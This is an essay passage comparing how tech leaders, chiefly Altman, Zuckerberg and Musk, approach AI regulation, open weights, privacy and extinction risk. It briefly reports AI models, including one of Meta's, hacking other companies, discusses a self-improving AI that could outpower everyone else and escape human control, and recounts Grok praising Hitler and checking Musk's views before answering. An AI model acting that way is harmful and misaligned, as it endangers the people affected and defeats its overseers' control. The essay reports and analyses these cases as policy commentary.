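Altman did not sign the statement, according to an AFP report in The Standard, *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare leaders warn*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, did. But OpenAI endorsed it, and Altman told reporters that the company had helped shape its language (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). In a podcast released the same day as the statement, he said that developers might have to pace their work to give society time to adapt, in a way that didn't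 feel like collusion. Collusion is a legal concern because competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back a product.

The list of signatories copied that evening in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) had 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Pachocki signed, as did Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi noted that xAI was conspicuously missing and quoted an estimate that about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Many of the companies' senior researchers want a brake, but it would be wrong to say the same of their staff as a whole.

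### DNA orders and private conversations

In June 2026 Altman, Amodei and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI signed a letter asking Congress to make companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA screen their orders. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, reports that the three men worry that AI will give more people the knowledge to make a biological weapon. Many sellers already screen voluntarily, and some of them also signed the letter.

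This is probably the most practical proposal that Altman has backed. It works whichever model an attacker uses, including an open-weight model that nobody monitors. Admittedly, it costs OpenAI nothing. It is also in tension with Cook's principle of data minimization, because the letter calls for sellers to keep records of what they sold for investigators to use later.

Altman has also asked for a privacy protection, one that isn't among the four rights Cook proposed in Brussels. In July 2025 he told the podcaster Theo Von that people confide in ChatGPT as they would in a therapist or a lawyer, yet a court could make OpenAI hand over what they said. He wanted the law to treat these conversations as confidential, as it does those with a doctor or lawyer. The protection would suit OpenAI as well as its users, because two months earlier a judge in the New York Times's copyright lawsuit had ordered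 the company to keep chats that it would otherwise have deleted.

Apple's servers keep no record that a court could demand, whereas legal confidentiality would prevent courts and the police from getting conversations that OpenAI still stores and could monitor. In September 2025 Altman wrote that automated systems would still look for serious misuse, and that people might review the worst cases, such as a threat to someone's life or a plan for a massive cyberattack. Doctors and lawyers already work with similar exceptions. A company can therefore take both privacy and frontier risk seriously, but its users have to trust it to apply the exceptions honestly.

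### Do the rules favor the companies that ask for them?

OpenAI and Google already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that critics fear that startups and open-source developers lack these resources, and that rules meant to make AI safer would entrench the biggest companies.

Hassabis and Lehane both reply that small developers would be exempt. That answer works for a startup building an app on someone else's model, but less well for a company about to catch up with the frontier, the competitor Google and OpenAI have most reason to fear. Still, a model that can help with a biological attack should face the same tests whoever made it, and the burden on the newcomer may be justified.

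An industry-funded regulator might also be too soft on its members. Google and Hassabis both cite FINRA, the body that American brokerage firms pay to regulate them. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that in the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", it labeled none, although one consultancy counted at least 13 that deserved the label. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio accepted the pragmatic case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted independent audits and a precise plan for making the tests mandatory.

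Good evidence supports the charge that companies ask for regulation in public and resist it in private, especially in OpenAI's case. TIME reported in June 2023, a month after Altman's Senate testimony, that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety measures for the most expensive models, arguing that such rules should be federal. Google also objected to the bill, which the governor vetoed. Preferring a federal law is a consistent position, but it has the same flaw as Cook's wish to put privacy law first.

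OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has also funded Leading the Future, a political group that campaigned against the sponsor of New York's AI safety law. OpenAI now says it supports that law. *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (OpenAI, 2026) says that Brockman acted in a personal capacity and that no outside group speaks for the company. In September Lehane endorsed four more California bills. He conceded that OpenAI had previously declined to back some of them and attributed the change to the recent jump in capabilities. These endorsements are better evidence of a change of mind than another essay would be, because the bills had passed the legislature and were awaiting the governor's decision, though this also means that OpenAI's support came late.

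### What to regulate first

In 2020 Pichai's position was close to Cook's, since both would have started with data protection. Google has since moved away from that position. Its 2026 paper lists privacy among the issues of everyday AI, alongside jobs and copyright, and proposes a separate regulator for frontier models. Altman would start with the most capable models and protect private conversations through a separate law. Neither man would delay frontier rules until a privacy law passes, and their position is stronger than Cook's on this point because Congress can work on both at once.

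Cook, Pichai and Altman all support regulation that could benefit their own companies. The privacy law Cook wants would probably cost Google far more than Apple. The frontier rules that Google and OpenAI want would bind both companies from the first day, which counts in their favor, but the rules would also bind any competitor trying to catch up.

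## Zuckerberg on open models and Musk on extinction

Mark Zuckerberg fears that rules for frontier models might concentrate power. For him, the worst outcome is a few companies or governments controlling advanced AI. He blames closed models and the gatekeepers who sell access to them. He wants developers to prevent this by making AI available to everyone, partly by releasing model weights.

### The 2024 case for open weights

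Zuckerberg argued for open models in an open letter in July 2024, on the day Meta released the largest model in its Llama 3.1 family. He began with developers, arguing that a company that builds on a closed model depends on a supplier that can change the model, the price or the terms. A company that has the weights can adapt the model and run it on its own machines, without sending its data to anyone. He compared open models to Linux, the free operating system that overtook proprietary versions of Unix.

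Zuckerberg was frank about Meta's own interest in open models. He wrote that one of his formative experiences was building services "constrained by what Apple will let us build on their platforms". He complained about Apple's fees, its arbitrary rules and the products it blocked, and he didn't want a competitor to gain the same hold over AI. Giving models away also cost Meta less than it would have cost OpenAI, because Meta's business didn't depend on selling access to them.

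In 2021 Apple began requiring apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, and Meta estimated that this would cost it about $10 billion in 2022. The rule is probably the most effective thing Cook has done for privacy outside Apple's own services, and he could impose it only because Apple decides what runs on an iPhone. Zuckerberg objects to Apple's control over developers, but Cook relies on it to give users control over their data.

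On safety, Zuckerberg separated accidents from deliberate misuse. He thought open models would have fewer accidents because many outsiders could inspect and test them. He argued that if everyone had models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions could use their greater computing power to restrain people who misused them. He added that keeping models closed wouldn't keep them from China, because spies could steal the weights.

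The argument about inspection is weaker for AI than for Linux. A programmer can find a faulty line of code and fix it, but nobody can read billions of parameters that way. Still, researchers can use an open model to run experiments that the owner of a closed one might not allow, and a lot of safety research depends on that access.

### From Llama to Muse

Zuckerberg never promised to release everything. In April 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta wouldn't open a model if a qualitative change in its capabilities made that irresponsible. He repeated this caution in July 2025 in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, which sets out his plan to give everyone a superintelligent assistant but warns that superintelligence will raise new safety concerns and that Meta must be "careful about what we choose to open source". When asked about this on an earnings call, he said his thinking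 hadn't particularly changed and Meta had never opened everything, as quoted in Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* That was accurate, but a year earlier he had presented open release as the safer course.

Meta's main releases in 2026 show how it applied this caution:

- In April it launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, and kept it proprietary. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg promised open models later.
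- In August it released Muse Glimmer, a small model derived from Muse. According to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), it has 30 billion parameters and comes under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone use, change and sell it.
- On 12 October it launched its strongest models, the Muse Wonder series, which Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) offers only through the company's own services. Fried (2026), in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*, reported that Meta wouldn't say whether it would open the weights.
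- Three days later it released the weights of Muse Spark Open, a much larger model than Glimmer, with 816 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a license with "limited commercial terms" that lets many developers use it for free.

Alexandr Wang, who runs the Superintelligence Labs, said Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). In August, when Meta promised to open Muse Spark 1.2, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) described it as Meta's most advanced model on the market. Meta had a better model by the time the weights came out. The delay is sensible because a few months of closed use can show a developer how people misuse a model while the developer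 can still respond. But it also means Meta keeps the weights of its best models private, as its competitors do.

Some critics expected this. The Week's *Meta* quotes the Bloomberg columnist Dave Lee, who said Meta lacked an all-powerful closed model only because it had failed to build a competitive one. Two months later, Meta had a model it considered competitive and kept the weights closed. That fits Lee's explanation, though a company sincerely worried about safety would have done the same.

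### Zuckerberg's balance of power

Zuckerberg published an op-ed in the Wall Street Journal on 28 July 2026, the day "Pacing the Frontier" came out. He asked whether a few institutions would control superintelligence or whether it would empower everyone, and he called a balance of power "the foundation of safety" (Washington Examiner, *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer*, 2026).

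He expanded this into a 6,500-word essay in August, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He argues that because people want conflicting things, no single superintelligence could be good to all of them, however well its makers aligned it. In his view, safety has to come from many AI agents, each serving a different person, that compete with and check one another. He thinks that someone with the only superintelligent lawyer could win cases unfairly, but that if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) quotes him as "more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks that others raise.

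The newsletter Platformer objected that Zuckerberg fears someone monopolizing AI more than people losing control of it. That fairly describes his priorities, but he does discuss loss of control, which Cook has not done in any detail. Zuckerberg accepts that an AI system able to improve itself could become more powerful than everyone else combined while using only a fraction of the world's computing power. He argues that companies should give such systems enough computing power to stay competitive and commit the large majority to people's own goals.

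This doesn't work on his own numbers. He says a self-improving system might get 100 times as much intelligence out of the same hardware. If it did, and no one else had the improvement, it would have far more intelligence with a tenth of the chips than everyone else would have with the other nine tenths.

Zuckerberg also says that once billions of people use and scrutinize personal agents, developers will have solved the problem of aligning AI with individuals' interests. But billions of people used Facebook while Cook was describing the trade in personal data as surveillance. Although wide use shows that people find a product useful, it's weak evidence that the product serves their interests and almost no evidence of how an AI system would behave if it had much more power.

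In *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, Chan and Ortutay (2026) report that AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable. Meta's own safety policy, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, lists loss of control as a catastrophic risk, alongside cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

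Zuckerberg mostly relies on developers, and on competition between them, to prevent harm. He opposes any policy that would delay American releases, even by a month. He also promised that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for new models and check each release against them. That is better than leaving the decision to him alone, but he controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, so he can replace directors who oppose him.

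### Weights that nobody can recall

The main objection to open weights is that a developer can't take them back. Once people have copied the files, the developer can't see how they use the model, ban an attacker or repair a fault in every copy. Users can also remove the safeguards by training the model further. In 2023, researchers at the nonprofit Palisade Research did this to a version of Llama 2 for less than $200.

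License terms do little to stop people who are willing to ignore them. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on an early Llama model, although Meta's terms prohibited military use. Meta said it hadn't authorized this, but it couldn't take the model back. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because its weights would be public, and said the model met its thresholds for release. The training may make misuse harder, but anyone who has the weights can keep trying to undo it.

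Zuckerberg's reply is more convincing on cyberattacks than on biology. He argues that defenders can use the same models as attackers and will have more computing power, and he points out that Hugging Face used open models to deal with its recent security incident. He also proposes that laboratories give the government unfinished versions of new models so it can find and fix weaknesses in critical systems before release. That's a good idea whatever one thinks of open weights. It helps less where defenders are slow to install fixes, as a small hospital may be, since an attacker might exploit a weakness long before then.

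To guard against biological and chemical weapons, Zuckerberg wants governments to control dangerous materials, which he thinks is easier than controlling knowledge, and to speed up the approval of treatments. He notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so. If harmful cases appear, he says, "we should adjust our strategy", which is much like Cook's plan to sort out the guardrails along the way. But this approach is riskier for open weights than for a product that Apple can update, because a developer can't adjust a model that strangers have already downloaded.

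The dispute became more urgent in the summer of 2026 because of the Chinese model Kimi K3. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* describes how it reached frontier-level performance with open weights. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, then organized a letter supporting open models, which Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI signed. Huang argued that such models give American developers and cyber defenders more tools. Amodei of Anthropic called for mandatory safety tests and tighter limits on chips and distillation (training one model on another's output), but didn't ask for a general ban on open weights. Zuckerberg defended distillation and opposed restricting foreign open models. Altman also supported open models, while selling closed ones and asking for a way to slow frontier AI development.

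Kimi K3 helps Zuckerberg's case, because an American release adds little danger if an equally capable model is already available. This supports Meta's practice of opening models that are somewhat behind the best, but it can't justify being the first to release a model with a new and dangerous ability. Mandatory tests would be most useful for such a model. Meta could accept these tests and still release most of its open models.

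Zuckerberg now also promises the kind of privacy Cook values. He wants personal agents to have a private mode in which even Meta can't see the user's information, although Axios noted in August that Meta could still use nearly every conversation with its existing assistant for training. Muse Spark Open goes further, since Meta says it can run on two of Apple's Mac Studio computers. A user who owns them needn't send any data to Apple or Meta, and can alter the model in ways that Apple wouldn't allow on Private Cloud Compute. Cook gives people control over their data inside a product that Apple controls, while open weights also give control of the model to anyone who uses it, including people planning attacks.

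### Musk's warnings

Elon Musk has warned publicly about extinction for longer than any of the other four. In his view, the worst harm would be a superintelligence that destroys humanity, and the causes are a reckless race between developers and AI that has the wrong values. His main statements are:

- In August 2014 he wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". That October he told an audience at MIT that it was probably "our biggest existential threat", compared building it to "summoning the demon" and suggested national and perhaps international oversight.
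- In July 2017 he told American state governors that AI was "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization". He said governments had to regulate it before anything went wrong, because by the time they reacted it would be too late.
- In March 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month pause. The pause was to cover any system more powerful than GPT-4, and governments were to impose it if laboratories refused.
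- In March 2024 he put the chance that AI would end humanity at about 10% or 20%. In February 2025 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that there was a 20% chance of annihilation.
- In July 2025, at the launch of xAI's model Grok 4, he said AI would most likely be good for humanity. If it wasn't, he added, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen".
- In January 2026 he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that people needed to be very careful with AI, to avoid ending up in a film like *The Terminator*. He also said it was better to be an optimist and wrong than a pessimist and right.

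Musk's probabilities are guesses, and he has never published a calculation behind them. Even the lowest would justify far more caution than Cook has asked for. His estimates changed little between 2024 and 2025, but he sounded more resigned to the risk in those years than he had in 2017.

### A truth-seeking AI

Musk's remedy is to build an AI that seeks the truth. In April 2023 he told the television host Tucker Carlson that an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humans, because we are an interesting part of it. This is a weak basis for safety, since scientists find mice interesting and still experiment on them. An AI that wanted to study humanity might keep only a few of us, or keep us in conditions we would hate.

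Musk would also need a reliable way to make a model value truth, and xAI's record isn't encouraging. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in posts on X, Musk's social network, and xAI apologized. Days later, users found that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's own opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI changed the model's instructions, but the episode supports Zuckerberg's complaint that a lab can impose its owner's values on everyone who uses its AI.

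Musk's critics also accuse him of hypocrisy over the pause. He incorporated xAI on 9 March 2023, about two weeks before the letter appeared. A six-month pause would have done xAI almost no harm, because it had no model close to GPT-4, and it would have given the company time to catch up.

Musk said that July that he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but that a pause didn't seem realistic, so he would try to build it well. In a deposition for his lawsuit against OpenAI, made public in February 2026, he testified that he had signed the letter because he wanted safety to be a priority. These reasons are at least coherent, because he could want every developer to pause and still keep building until the others agreed to stop.

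xAI's later conduct is better evidence than the dates. If Musk had joined the race to make it safer, his company should have been more careful than the others. Instead, the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the pause letter, gave xAI a D for safety in July 2025, the same grade as Meta and lower than OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Musk had also tried adding a competitor to a race he thought was reckless once before. He helped found OpenAI in 2015 partly as a counterweight to Google, and he now considers OpenAI dangerous too.

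Musk's support for outside oversight is more convincing. In August 2024 he backed SB 1047, the California safety bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed, although its rules would probably have applied to xAI too. Axios reported that in July 2026 he also praised Hassabis's proposal for a body to test frontier models. Unlike that praise, the California bill could have cost him money and taken up his time. Cook has never publicly backed a comparable law on frontier risk.

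### Musk's threat to ban Apple devices

In June 2024, hours after Apple announced its ChatGPT deal, Musk attacked Cook on privacy. He wrote that if Apple integrated OpenAI into its operating system, he would ban Apple devices at his companies as "an unacceptable security violation". Visitors would have to leave theirs at the door in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals. When Cook posted about the new features, Musk told him to "stop this creepy spyware". He also said it was absurd to think Apple could protect users' data once OpenAI had it.

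Musk was wrong to call Apple's ChatGPT integration "spyware," because Siri asks users for permission before sending their data to ChatGPT. But he had a point that Apple can't verify what OpenAI does with the data afterward.

Musk had other reasons to dislike the deal, since he was suing OpenAI at the time and xAI was competing with it. In August 2025 xAI and X sued Apple and OpenAI, alleging that the arrangement shut competitors out. When Apple chose Google's models in January 2026, Musk called that "an unreasonable concentration of power for Google". By then his complaint about Apple's partners concerned concentrated power, and it sounded more like Zuckerberg's than like Musk's 2024 privacy warning.

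That same month, Musk's own company faced a privacy scandal because people had used Grok to turn photos of real women and children into sexualized images. Three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. The victims didn't have to be Grok users, so no privacy setting of their own could have protected them. The senators were asking Cook to use the control over other companies' apps that Zuckerberg wants to take away from him. Musk wants a public regulator with power over developers, but until one exists he is asking people to trust xAI, much as Cook asked them to trust OpenAI.
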